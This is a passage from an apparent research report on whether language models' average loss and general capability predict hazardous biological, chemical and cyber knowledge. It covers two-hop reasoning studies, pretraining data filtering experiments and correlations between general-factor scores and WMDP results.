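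The difference could have come from the training text, of which about 58% was rich in facts and 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore trained more models at the smallest budget, varying the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%. Increasing the share of text relevant to a skill raised the best model size for that skill. But when knowledge and code had equal shares of relevant text, the best model size was still larger for knowledge. The researchers did not repeat this check at larger budgets, which would have meant training well over 1,000 more models. They suspect that facts are harder to compress, because one rule of a programming language helps to predict millions of lines of code, while a person's date of birth helps to predict very little else.

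The text used to measure average loss also mattered. Roberts and colleagues compared samples of general web pages, educational web pages and code. With their standard training text, the model size that seemed best differed between samples by more than 30% at the smallest compute budget and by more than 10% at each of the three largest. When they also varied the training text at the smallest budget, the difference reached almost 50%. Loss on each sample closely tracked either knowledge or code, and no sample balanced the two.

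These results suggest that two models with equal average loss can differ in factual recall and reasoning ability, although Roberts and colleagues did not test this directly. At a fixed compute budget, average loss is high for very small models, falls to a minimum as model size increases, and rises again for very large ones. Two models on opposite sides of the minimum can therefore have the same loss. The larger one should be better at recalling facts, and the smaller one, trained on more text, should be better at code.

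The difference is probably small among models trained on the same text, because size hardly affected the relation between loss and test scores in experiments by Du and colleagues and by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. A forecaster comparing two models with equal loss should probably give more weight to their training text than to their size.

Roberts and colleagues used code as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define. Predicting the next line of a correct program takes some reasoning, but it also depends on familiarity with the language and its libraries, and it is quite different from working out why a cell culture died. Their result is good evidence that model size and training data affect knowledge and code differently, but weaker evidence about reasoning in general.

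### Joining facts in the weights and in the prompt

Suppose one document names the architect of a museum and another names the town where that architect grew up. Answering the question "Where did the museum's architect grow up?" requires both facts. Researchers call this a two-hop question because you need to find the architect's name before you can use it to find the town.

A model with both documents in its prompt only has to find the two sentences and connect them. If both facts are stored in its weights instead, it has to recall the architect and then use that name to recall the town. Writing out its reasoning makes this more like having the documents in the prompt, because it puts the architect's name in the model's context.

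Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested these cases with invented facts, so that no model could have memorised the combined answers. They created 693 chains, each giving a fictional character's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. They fine-tuned four models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on these facts. For 450 chains, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, to teach the models how to join facts. They tested the models on the other 243 chains.

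The table also includes results from two easier arrangements and from a second set of experiments, in which one fact in each pair was real. The last three rows cover only Llama 3 8B.

| Where the two facts came from | Written reasoning? | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Yes | High |
| Both invented, in separate training documents | No | No better than chance |
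| Both invented, in the same training document | No | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt among unrelated facts | No | Above chance |
| One invented, one real and learned in pretraining | No | About 20% |

The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, so missing knowledge cannot explain the failure in the second row. In the experiment with one real fact, Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had joined every pair of facts it recalled, its accuracy would have been roughly 65%. Its accuracy was 20%, so it joined about three in ten of those pairs.

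A model processes text through its layers in order, so it can't use the first fact to look up the second if the second is stored in an earlier layer. Balesni and colleagues tried to fix the failure by training the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, but accuracy did not improve. They suspect that the model learns to represent the middle item, such as the spouse, as an answer to give, and that it can't use this representation to look up the second fact.

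#### Newer work on the same failure

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for that explanation. (These are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied biology novices.) The researchers trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on artificial facts. The training data included every fact separately but combined only some of them into two-hop examples. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already been the second step in a training example. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

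The lower layers found the middle item correctly. The upper layers had learned to turn an item into an output word, but they had never learned to look up facts that the model had seen only on their own. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues made the model pass its text through the same layers twice, the second pass could use the same stored facts as the first, and the failure largely disappeared.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) argues that models fail to join new facts because fine-tuning stores each one as something to output. It reports that models do join facts stored in the form they use for looking things up, and do so more often than with facts they already knew. If so, the complete failure that Balesni and colleagues saw was partly caused by how they added the facts, and it is weaker evidence about facts that a model learned in pretraining.

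Whether a model can combine facts without writing out its reasoning probably matters little for most dangerous tasks, because current models usually reason in writing, and that was enough for Balesni and colleagues' models to combine the facts. It matters more for anyone who hopes models won't combine scattered pieces of hazardous information, because a model that recalls each piece can combine them in its written reasoning.

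Models can also fail when the facts are in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess when the prompt also contains distracting statements. A small model they trained on such problems guessed for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy. Real troubleshooting involves a lot of irrelevant information, so an open-book test with only the needed facts in the prompt could overstate how well a model would do in practice.

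#### Inferring something that no document states

A two-hop question specifies which facts to connect. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues set models a harder problem, which was to work out something their training data only implied. In one of five tasks, they fine-tuned a model on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

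The models sometimes succeeded even when putting the same examples in the prompt did not work. GPT-4 also did better than the older GPT-3.5, which is slight evidence that this ability grows with general capability. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies the related ability to use facts from earlier training to make sense of later examples.

These results favour the counterargument, because they suggest that a model can sometimes reconstruct a fact that nobody wrote down. But the fine-tuning data contained many consistent clues to a single answer. In ordinary pretraining text, clues to a rare fact would be few and separated by a great deal of unrelated material. Many rare facts, such as one supplier having shipped a faulty batch of nutrient, leave no clues in other documents and so cannot be deduced from them.

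### A theory of combined skills

The experiments on joining facts use small, artificial puzzles. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) ask more generally what falling loss implies about a model's ability to combine skills. Their theory comes closest to a mathematical version of the premise that average loss tracks general skill.

"A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models" assumes that understanding any piece of text takes several basic skills, drawn at random from a large set. It also assumes that comprehension questions can measure a model's understanding, and that the model's error rate on them falls as its average loss approaches the minimum that no model could avoid.

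The first result is that a model with a low error rate must be competent at most skills. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common skills and each piece of text requires five of them. A model that completely lacked 5% of the skills would fail about 23% of pieces, because any of the five required skills could be one it lacks. A model that fails only 1% of pieces can completely lack at most about 0.2% of the skills.

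The second result is that dividing a model's error rate by $k$ makes it as good at groups of $k$ skills as it previously was at single skills. For example, joining four random pieces of text makes one long piece that needs about four times as many skills. If the model fails a share $\theta$ of the single pieces, it fails at most a share $4\theta$ of the long ones. So when $\theta$ falls to a quarter of its old value, the model handles the long pieces at least as well as it used to handle single ones.

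No model could have practised every combination of skills. Ten thousand skills form about $8 \times 10^{17}$ groups of five, far more than the number of tokens in any training set. If the assumptions hold, falling loss therefore implies that a model can combine skills in ways that never appeared in its training text.

The theory supports the second premise, but it is less useful for forecasting than it seems. In the example with 10,000 skills, the model might lack 0.2% of them, or 20 skills, and a dangerous task could depend on one of those. If that skill is also rare, the text that requires it hardly affects the error rate, which is the dilution problem again. The theory's guarantees also cover most skills but not every one, so they give no reason to think that a model will know a particular rare fact.

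Random mixing is the assumption that matters most. Everyday skills such as arithmetic, grammar and following an argument appear together in all sorts of text, but specialised laboratory knowledge mostly appears in specialised papers, alongside similar knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on every fact it needed, yet it still could not use a fact as the second step if that fact had only appeared alone.

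## What happens when hazardous facts are left out of training

Researchers can directly test whether hazardous knowledge is separable from general skill by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the hazardous text. If models pick up rare facts from the rest of their training, the model trained without the text should still do fairly well on hazardous questions. If hazardous knowledge and general skill depend on each other, that model should score lower on tests of both. If they are separable, only its scores on hazardous questions should fall.

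### Filtering the training text

EleutherAI ran this experiment with AISI and the University of Oxford. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture of web pages, academic papers, Wikipedia and worked instructions. The models had the same design and training settings, so large differences between their scores should come from their training text.

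The team built a two-stage filter. A Meta language model extracted specialised terms from 15,231 papers that WMDP's creators had labelled as close to hazardous knowledge, and 6,178 of these terms made up the final blocklist. Any document with two or more blocklisted terms went to a small classifier, which assessed whether the document's content was close to hazardous knowledge.

The strong filter used only the blocklist and discarded every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter also used only the blocklist in the main phase, but in the final phase it added the classifier and removed 4.96% of the documents. On a set of labelled documents, the blocklist flagged 98% of those close to hazardous knowledge, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

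### Weaknesses in the WMDP questions

Before comparing the models, the team had to deal with problems in the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's original biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the team showed three language models only the answer options, without the questions, the models were right 50% to 55% of the time. All three chose the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20.

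A model could therefore score 46% on the original biology questions without knowing any biology. A score close to 25% is still good evidence of ignorance, as Li and colleagues argued, but a middling score is weak evidence either way.

Real knowledge may still help a model answer some of the 405 questions, but those questions are a poor test of rare facts. In one published example, the right option is the only accurate description of how a flu virus copies itself, so a model could pick it from general biology without seeing the question.

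The team made two harder versions of the test. One drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868 in the usual format. The other uses 1,076 questions and shows the model each answer separately. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer given the question, adjust for the answer's length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. The model can't compare the options or rule any out, but guessing still scores 25%.

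### Scores with and without the hazardous text

The table shows the scores on both versions, the score on MMLU, and the average across MMLU and three other general tests. Those three cover physical common sense, everyday situations, and predicting the last word of a passage.

| Training text | Multiple choice | Options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
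| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On 1,076 questions, a guesser's score typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points through luck alone, so even 26.8% is not clearly above chance.

The filtered models kept some of their advantage on the multiple-choice version. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

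$$0.25 + 0.75k$$

By this formula, the unfiltered model could answer about 24% of the questions without guessing, and the model with the strong filter about 14%. That 14% could come from tricks that still worked after the clean-up, or from ordinary biology that helps a model rule out wrong options.

The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check this, the team further trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on about 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 percentage points, so the gap remained.

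General performance barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from the last-word test, where scores were unstable. The paper reports 47.1% for the unfiltered model on that test in one set of results and 51.9% in another. On the other three tests, the weakly filtered and unfiltered models scored almost the same. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points.

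This is an example of the dilution problem, since someone who saw only the general scores could not tell which model had lost its recall of facts close to biological hazards. The team compared test scores rather than average loss, but average loss over all text would probably not show the difference either.

The filter targeted almost exactly the facts in the test, because the labelled papers behind its blocklist include those that WMDP's creators used to write their questions. A developer filtering for a less well-defined hazard might lack this advantage and miss more.

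### Supplying the missing passage

The same project included an open-book test. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts from the labelled papers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about them. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Every model took the test both with and without the abstracts.

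The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts and nearly as well as the unfiltered model with them. EleutherAI suggests in its summary that a small gap remained because the best answers draw on both the abstract and what a model learned in training.

The filtered models failed the closed-book test because they lacked facts, and they could use those facts once someone supplied them. This is good evidence for one claim in the counterargument, that lacking rare facts doesn't hold a model back if a user can provide them.

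But the test required very little skill, because the questions were meant to be trivial with the abstract at hand. The result shows that filtering left reading comprehension mostly intact. The test did not measure whether the models could diagnose a failed experiment or plan a long project. Each model also received exactly the right abstract and no misleading material, as it would from a perfect search. Guo and colleagues found that distracting statements can reduce a model to guessing.

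EleutherAI adds that a model with a search tool may offer limited uplift, because people can use the search tool themselves. This is consistent with the virology exercise, in which novices who had the key paper got no measurable benefit from models. The argument is less convincing for tasks that require finding and combining dozens of papers.

### What missing text costs in compute

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering in terms of training compute, which let them check whether it grows or shrinks as models get larger. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

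The study compared two kinds of filter. Document filtering discards any document that a classifier labels as medical. Token filtering works on individual tokens within a document, either by letting the model read the medical tokens without training it to predict them or by replacing them with a blank placeholder. Document filtering leaves in a lot of medical text because medical words appear in all sorts of documents, and only about 23% of the documents contained none. It also discards a lot of harmless text, since about half the tokens in the documents labelled medical were not medical.

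To express the damage as a slowdown, Rathi and Radford first plotted medical loss against training compute for the unfiltered models. On logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

$$L = aC^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the medical loss, $C$ is the compute, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants. They then took a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ and measured its medical loss, $L_f$. The line gives the compute $C_b$ that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

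$$C_b = \left(\frac{a}{L_f}\right)^{1/\alpha} \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

When medical tokens were replaced with placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute.

These ratios look so large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If ten times more compute lowered medical loss by 10%, for example, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean that the filtered model's medical loss was 50% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 30 would mean it was 17% higher. The figure of 7,000 is also uncertain because Rathi and Radford's models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so they probably had to extrapolate the loss trend to far less compute than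 their smallest model used.

The trend with model size matters more for forecasting. Filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones, so the slowdown from filtering increased. If general skill could make up for missing facts, the gap should have narrowed. Some of the filtered models' improvement probably came from general progress, and some may have come from medical text that the classifier missed.

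#### Answering medical questions

Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The models' scores did not drop noticeably in the humanities or in science subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly.

The models also wrote answers to health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. Token filtering made them about three or four times less relevant and coherent. It lowered their correctness by a factor of 10 or 20 (the paper gives both figures). On ordinary instructions, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

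Some of the wrong answers were fluent, such as one that linked dry lips to cancer. One would expect this from a model with intact language skills and no medical facts. Others were incoherent. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". A model that has never learned a subject's basic vocabulary may be unable to apply its general skill to that subject, even if the skill works elsewhere.

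Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. The models evidently kept much of what they had learned about medicine before filtering began.

### Weapons information and viral proteins

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained pairs of models, one with and one without the documents that a classifier had flagged as containing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied coverage.) They describe the models only as medium-sized.

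Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 percentage points. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The same calculation gives a 42% reduction for EleutherAI's strong filter on the 868 multiple-choice questions, and 50% for its weak filter. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed, but at least half of the advantage over guessing remained in all three cases.

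Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop in performance on MMLU, code or prose, while results in mathematics were noisy. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues also found it hard to tell which documents contain the relevant facts. Their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. When they used it as a second check on the documents their chosen classifier had flagged, the filtered model scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered one. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

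Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models trained on proteins instead of text in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.008 nats. At 650 million parameters, it raised the loss on viral proteins by about 0.4 nats.

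The study also gives an unusually direct estimate of how much general improvement carries over to a subject left out of training. One test compared the models' predictions of mutation effects with laboratory measurements. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the rank correlation between predictions and measurements for viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained without viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval: 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

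So scale alone brought back only about a third of the improvement. But most of the damage at the largest size was in a single family, the retroviruses, so that share could be quite different for another subject. Protein models also can't read an explanation or reason in words, the abilities the counterargument relies on.

### Two ways to read the results

These results give a lot of support to people who distrust average loss. General performance held steady while recall of hazardous or stand-in facts fell, sometimes to chance. Larger models did not close the gap at the sizes tested. In a University of Oxford announcement, Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers on the EleutherAI project, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". On this view, a forecaster has to know which facts a model has learned, which neither average loss nor general test scores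 can show.

People who favour the counterargument can cite the open-book result from the same project. The filtered models had lost the facts but could still use them when given an abstract in the prompt, which restored nearly all of their performance. Casper's description fits the closed-book scores but is too strong for a model connected to a search engine. If a model can look up the facts, a forecaster should worry about its general skill rather than what it has memorised.

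Which reading is right depends on whether a real user could find the missing facts. The open-book questions came from published abstracts, so anyone who knew what to look for could find the answers. That makes the second reading more convincing for well-documented facts than for unpublished details or facts the user doesn't know are missing.

Neither reading settles whether general skill is the hard part of a dangerous task. WMDP mostly tests facts, so both sides would predict lower scores after those facts are removed. A better experiment would test filtered and unfiltered models on troubleshooting, using a test such as the Virology Capabilities Test, with all the relevant facts supplied. If the filtered model still did worse, the unfiltered model must have learned something from the removed papers beyond those facts.

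EleutherAI suspects that filtering works for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere. This would explain why other researchers who filtered toxic text out of training had much less success at preventing bad behaviour. If so, filtering should also work poorly on general skills such as troubleshooting. Troubleshooting appears in car manuals, programming forums and cookery columns, and no filter could remove it without removing most of the training data.

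### Would the results hold for frontier models?

The language models in these experiments were small. EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored only 45% on MMLU, and with a correction for guessing, it could answer about 15% of the questions when the options were hidden. The model therefore had little knowledge to begin with, and filtering removed a modest amount of it.

Larger models may need fewer documents to learn a fact. EleutherAI's blocklist missed about 2% of the relevant documents in its test set. If the missed documents contain the same facts as the removed ones, the filter makes each hazardous fact about 50 times rarer. Gu and colleagues' measurements suggest that a model about 30 times larger can learn facts 50 times rarer. The filter worked at 6.9 billion parameters, and a model 30 times larger would have roughly 200 billion, well below the 1.6 trillion of DeepSeek V4 Pro. This calculation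 extrapolates far beyond the small models they measured, but it shows how the same filter could fail at a much larger size.

Rathi and Radford share this worry. Filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they suggest that this trend could reverse in more capable models, which might also learn from a few examples in the prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

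The benchmark questions are another limitation. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that models have quickly saturated the public biology benchmarks, and that these benchmarks nearly always miss many complexities of real work. A filtered model that fails such a benchmark probably lacks the facts it tests, but may know other facts that matter more.

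None of the experiments involved a long task, where a missing fact could matter more or less than it does in a quiz. A capable model might detect the gap, search for the fact and continue. Or it might miss the gap because its training covered too little of the subject for it to identify what to search for. The open-book test removed that difficulty by giving the model the right abstract every time.

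Filtering might also achieve less in computer security. AISI's simulated networks contain common weaknesses, and many documents about such weaknesses also teach ordinary programming and system administration. Filtering out those documents would probably damage a model's general coding skill.

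## Whether hazardous scores follow general capability across models

The filtering experiments compared models that differed only in their training data. Another approach is to check, across many models from different developers, whether those that do well on ordinary tests also do well on tests of hazardous knowledge. If they nearly always do, a forecaster could learn a lot about a model's hazardous knowledge from its ordinary scores. This approach requires a single number for general capability, which researchers calculate using a method borrowed from psychology.

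### How to extract a general capability factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained the pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the same analysis to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

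The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Some benchmarks are harder than others, so researchers convert each score to the number of standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average. If $z_{ij}$ is the converted score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight given to that benchmark, the model's overall score is

$$g_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

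Principal component analysis weights the benchmarks so that the models' overall scores vary as much as possible, with the squared weights adding up to 1. If every benchmark gets a positive weight and the overall score accounts for most of the differences between models, researchers call that score a general capability factor.

The factor can hide a model's strengths. Suppose four benchmarks each have a weight of 0.5, and two of them test biology. A model one standard deviation above average on all four gets an overall score of 2. A model two standard deviations above average on the biology tests and average on the others also gets a 2.

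Researchers usually report how much of the variation between models the factor explains. If every pair of $K$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the factor explains about 81% of the variation. Even if the benchmarks were unrelated, the formula would give 20% for five benchmarks and 8% for 12, so a high percentage is less impressive when it comes from a small set of benchmarks.

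### How much the factor explains

Several recent studies have found a strong general factor in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a 6 July 2026 copy of the company's leaderboard, which included newer models and four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) extracted the factor from open models' scores to compare it with scores on safety tests, including WMDP.

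| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, before post-training | 27 | 12 | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues, after post-training | 26 | 12 | 70.8% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

Zhu's 96 entries include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings. Haznitrama and colleagues used factor analysis, a related method that counts only the variation the benchmarks share. For comparison, the general factor in human mental tests typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation.

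#### Findings that don't fit a single factor

Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. If coding and hard academic knowledge were that independent, one general score would be a poor guide to both cyber and biological hazards. But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in that comparison, and if the correlation was computed from about nine models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.64 to 0.69. MMLU-Pro is also fairly new, so most models with both scores are probably recent ones that already do well on HumanEval, which leaves little variation in their HumanEval scores.

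Epoch AI found that Anthropic's models are strong in software engineering but weak in mathematics, which also suggests a second dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues found a larger exception when they gave models visual puzzles that require working out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on these puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, although the study tested just ten models. The weak correlation could matter in a laboratory, where a beginner may need a model to interpret a photograph of dying cells.

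Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. According to Zhu, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three among 29 models, while Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight among 60. The number depends on the set of tests and the rule for deciding when to count another factor. These findings are compatible with a large general factor, but a dangerous skill could still depend on something else.

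### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

Ren and colleagues compared the factor directly with hazardous knowledge. Their models came from eight developers and had from about half a billion to 180 billion parameters. They built the factor from 12 benchmarks of common sense, logic, mathematics, reading and academic knowledge, leaving out WMDP. They ranked the models by general capability and by WMDP score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They also correlated WMDP scores with the compute used to train each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 post-trained models.

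| WMDP subject | With general capability, before post-training | With general capability, after post-training | With training compute, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −92.5% | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Chemistry | −90.8% | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | −88.4% | −86.0% | −85.7% |

The minus signs are there because Ren and colleagues scored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model. On WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, a model that answers more questions correctly gets a lower safety score. A figure of −87.5% therefore means that more capable models usually answered more of the hazardous biology questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.875 between capability and accuracy.

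These correlations are strong. For comparison, Ren and colleagues point out that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. Among the post-trained models, the 12 benchmarks that make up the factor correlated with it at 61.5% to 89.7%. WMDP biology was near the top of that range even though it was not used to build the factor.

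But the factor measures factual knowledge as well as general skill, because it includes MMLU and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, which both test a lot of factual knowledge. MedQA followed the factor most closely of all 12 benchmarks, while MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, followed it least closely. Part of the correlation with WMDP biology may therefore be between two kinds of biological knowledge. A factor built only from reasoning tests that need little specialist knowledge would better test the premise that general skill is the hard part.

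The weaknesses in WMDP's questions could also raise the correlation, because more capable models are probably better at ruling out implausible options. Some of the rise in WMDP scores would then reflect better test-taking rather than more hazardous knowledge.

Results on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests of cyber behaviour, were much more mixed. On its exploit test, the correlation with general capability was −37.5% before post-training and −50.3% after it. Exploiting a software flaw may depend less on general capability than answering questions about cybersecurity does. Alternatively, most of these models may have done so badly that their ranking was largely noise. On another part, which measures how often a model responds safely, the correlation was 40.4% among post-trained models. That result probably reflects how developers trained the models to respond to dangerous requests, and is little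 evidence of what the models could do.

#### None of these figures uses loss

Ren and colleagues did not measure average loss, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. Training compute is the nearest substitute, because more compute usually lowers the loss of models trained on the same text in the same way. But the models they tested came from developers that used different training text, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the text can greatly change how loss relates to test scores.

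Researchers could easily run a direct version of the test on open models. They would measure each model's loss on the same broad sample of text and correlate it with WMDP scores. They would need to express loss per character rather than per token, because the models split text into tokens differently. They could then check whether loss predicts hazardous knowledge as well as compute does.

Repeating the original test on current frontier models would require a harder measure of hazardous knowledge, since models have saturated the public biology benchmarks. The correlation might also be weaker among models of similar capability. If capability and hazardous knowledge have a correlation of 0.875 across a set of models, halving the range of capability while keeping the scatter around the trend the same lowers the correlation to about 0.67. Reducing the range to a quarter lowers it to about 0.41.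 This year's leading models span a narrow range, so a forecaster comparing them could be overconfident if they rely on a result from models that differ 360-fold in size.

### Why the correlation doesn't show dependence

Knowledge of hazardous facts and general skill could be correlated across models even if neither improves the other. A larger model trained on more of the web learns more rare facts and also gets better at reasoning. Similarly, height is correlated with vocabulary among schoolchildren because older children are taller and know more words.

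A simple model shows how strong such a correlation could be. Let $S$ stand for the scale of training, $F$ for knowledge of hazardous facts and $G$ for general skill:

$$F = S + u, \qquad G = S + v$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are unrelated influences, such as how many virology papers a model read and how well its developer trained it to reason. If $S$ has a standard deviation of 1, and $u$ and $v$ each have one of 0.5, the correlation between $F$ and $G$ is

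$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5^2} = 0.8$$

Facts and skill do not affect each other in this model, yet the correlation is about as high as the one Ren and colleagues found for chemistry.

There is good evidence that scale explains much of the real correlation. In Ren and colleagues' data, training compute predicted WMDP biology scores at least as well as the general factor did, and among models before post-training, compute and the factor were 96.5% correlated. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor on a large public leaderboard appears to be a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the overlap between tests therefore remains after accounting for scale.

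Developers do not publish parameter counts for many frontier models, so researchers use release date as a rough substitute. Newer models tend to be larger, but they also have better training data and methods. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of his five core benchmarks. When he removed that trend, the share explained by the general factor fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu also found that the leading factor followed release date, but the estimate of how much adjusting for date weakened it was very uncertain.

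Developers' shared habits can also make scores correlate. Krakauer notes that models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and that developers try to improve scores on benchmarks they already know. If most developers work on coding, mathematics and science at the same time, scores in all three will rise together whether or not the skills have anything in common.

The correlation can still be useful for prediction. As long as developers keep training larger models on similar text, a more capable model will probably know more hazardous facts. The prediction fails when something changes a model's hazardous knowledge without changing its general skill. For example, filtering hazardous text out of the training data leaves general scores almost unchanged. So we would expect a high correlation whether hazardous knowledge depends on general skill or merely accompanies it.

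### What remains after removing the factor

The variation that general capability doesn't explain may be the more informative part of the data. The share of variation that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation. For WMDP biology after post-training, that is $0.875^2$, or about 77%, which leaves about 23% unexplained, compared with about 34% for chemistry and 26% for cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues correlated rankings, so these are shares of the variation in models' ranks.

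With 26 models, a remainder of 23% means that a model's rank on WMDP biology typically differs by about 3.6 places from the rank predicted from its general capability. That difference could matter a lot to someone deciding whether a particular model needs extra safeguards.

To find out what the remainder consists of, researchers can fit a line that predicts each model's hazardous score $h_i$ from its general score $g_i$, and then calculate how far the model is above or below that line:

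$$e_i = h_i - (a + b\,g_i)$$

A model with a large positive $e_i$ scores higher on hazardous knowledge than its general capability predicts. Researchers could check whether such models were trained on more scientific papers, have more parameters or come from the same developer. Some of $e_i$ will be noise, and some will come from errors in measuring general capability, so a large value for one model on one test is only weak evidence that the model has unusual hazardous knowledge.

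A second test of related knowledge helps to separate real differences from noise. Suppose both WMDP biology and an ordinary microbiology exam have a correlation of 0.875 with general capability. If neither has anything else in common with the other, the correlation between them should be about 0.77. If it is 0.90 instead, the correlation that remains after removing general capability is

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.875^2}{1 - 0.875^2} \approx 0.57$$

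Models that did unexpectedly well on one test would then tend to do so on the other, which would suggest that both tests draw on biological knowledge that the general factor doesn't capture.

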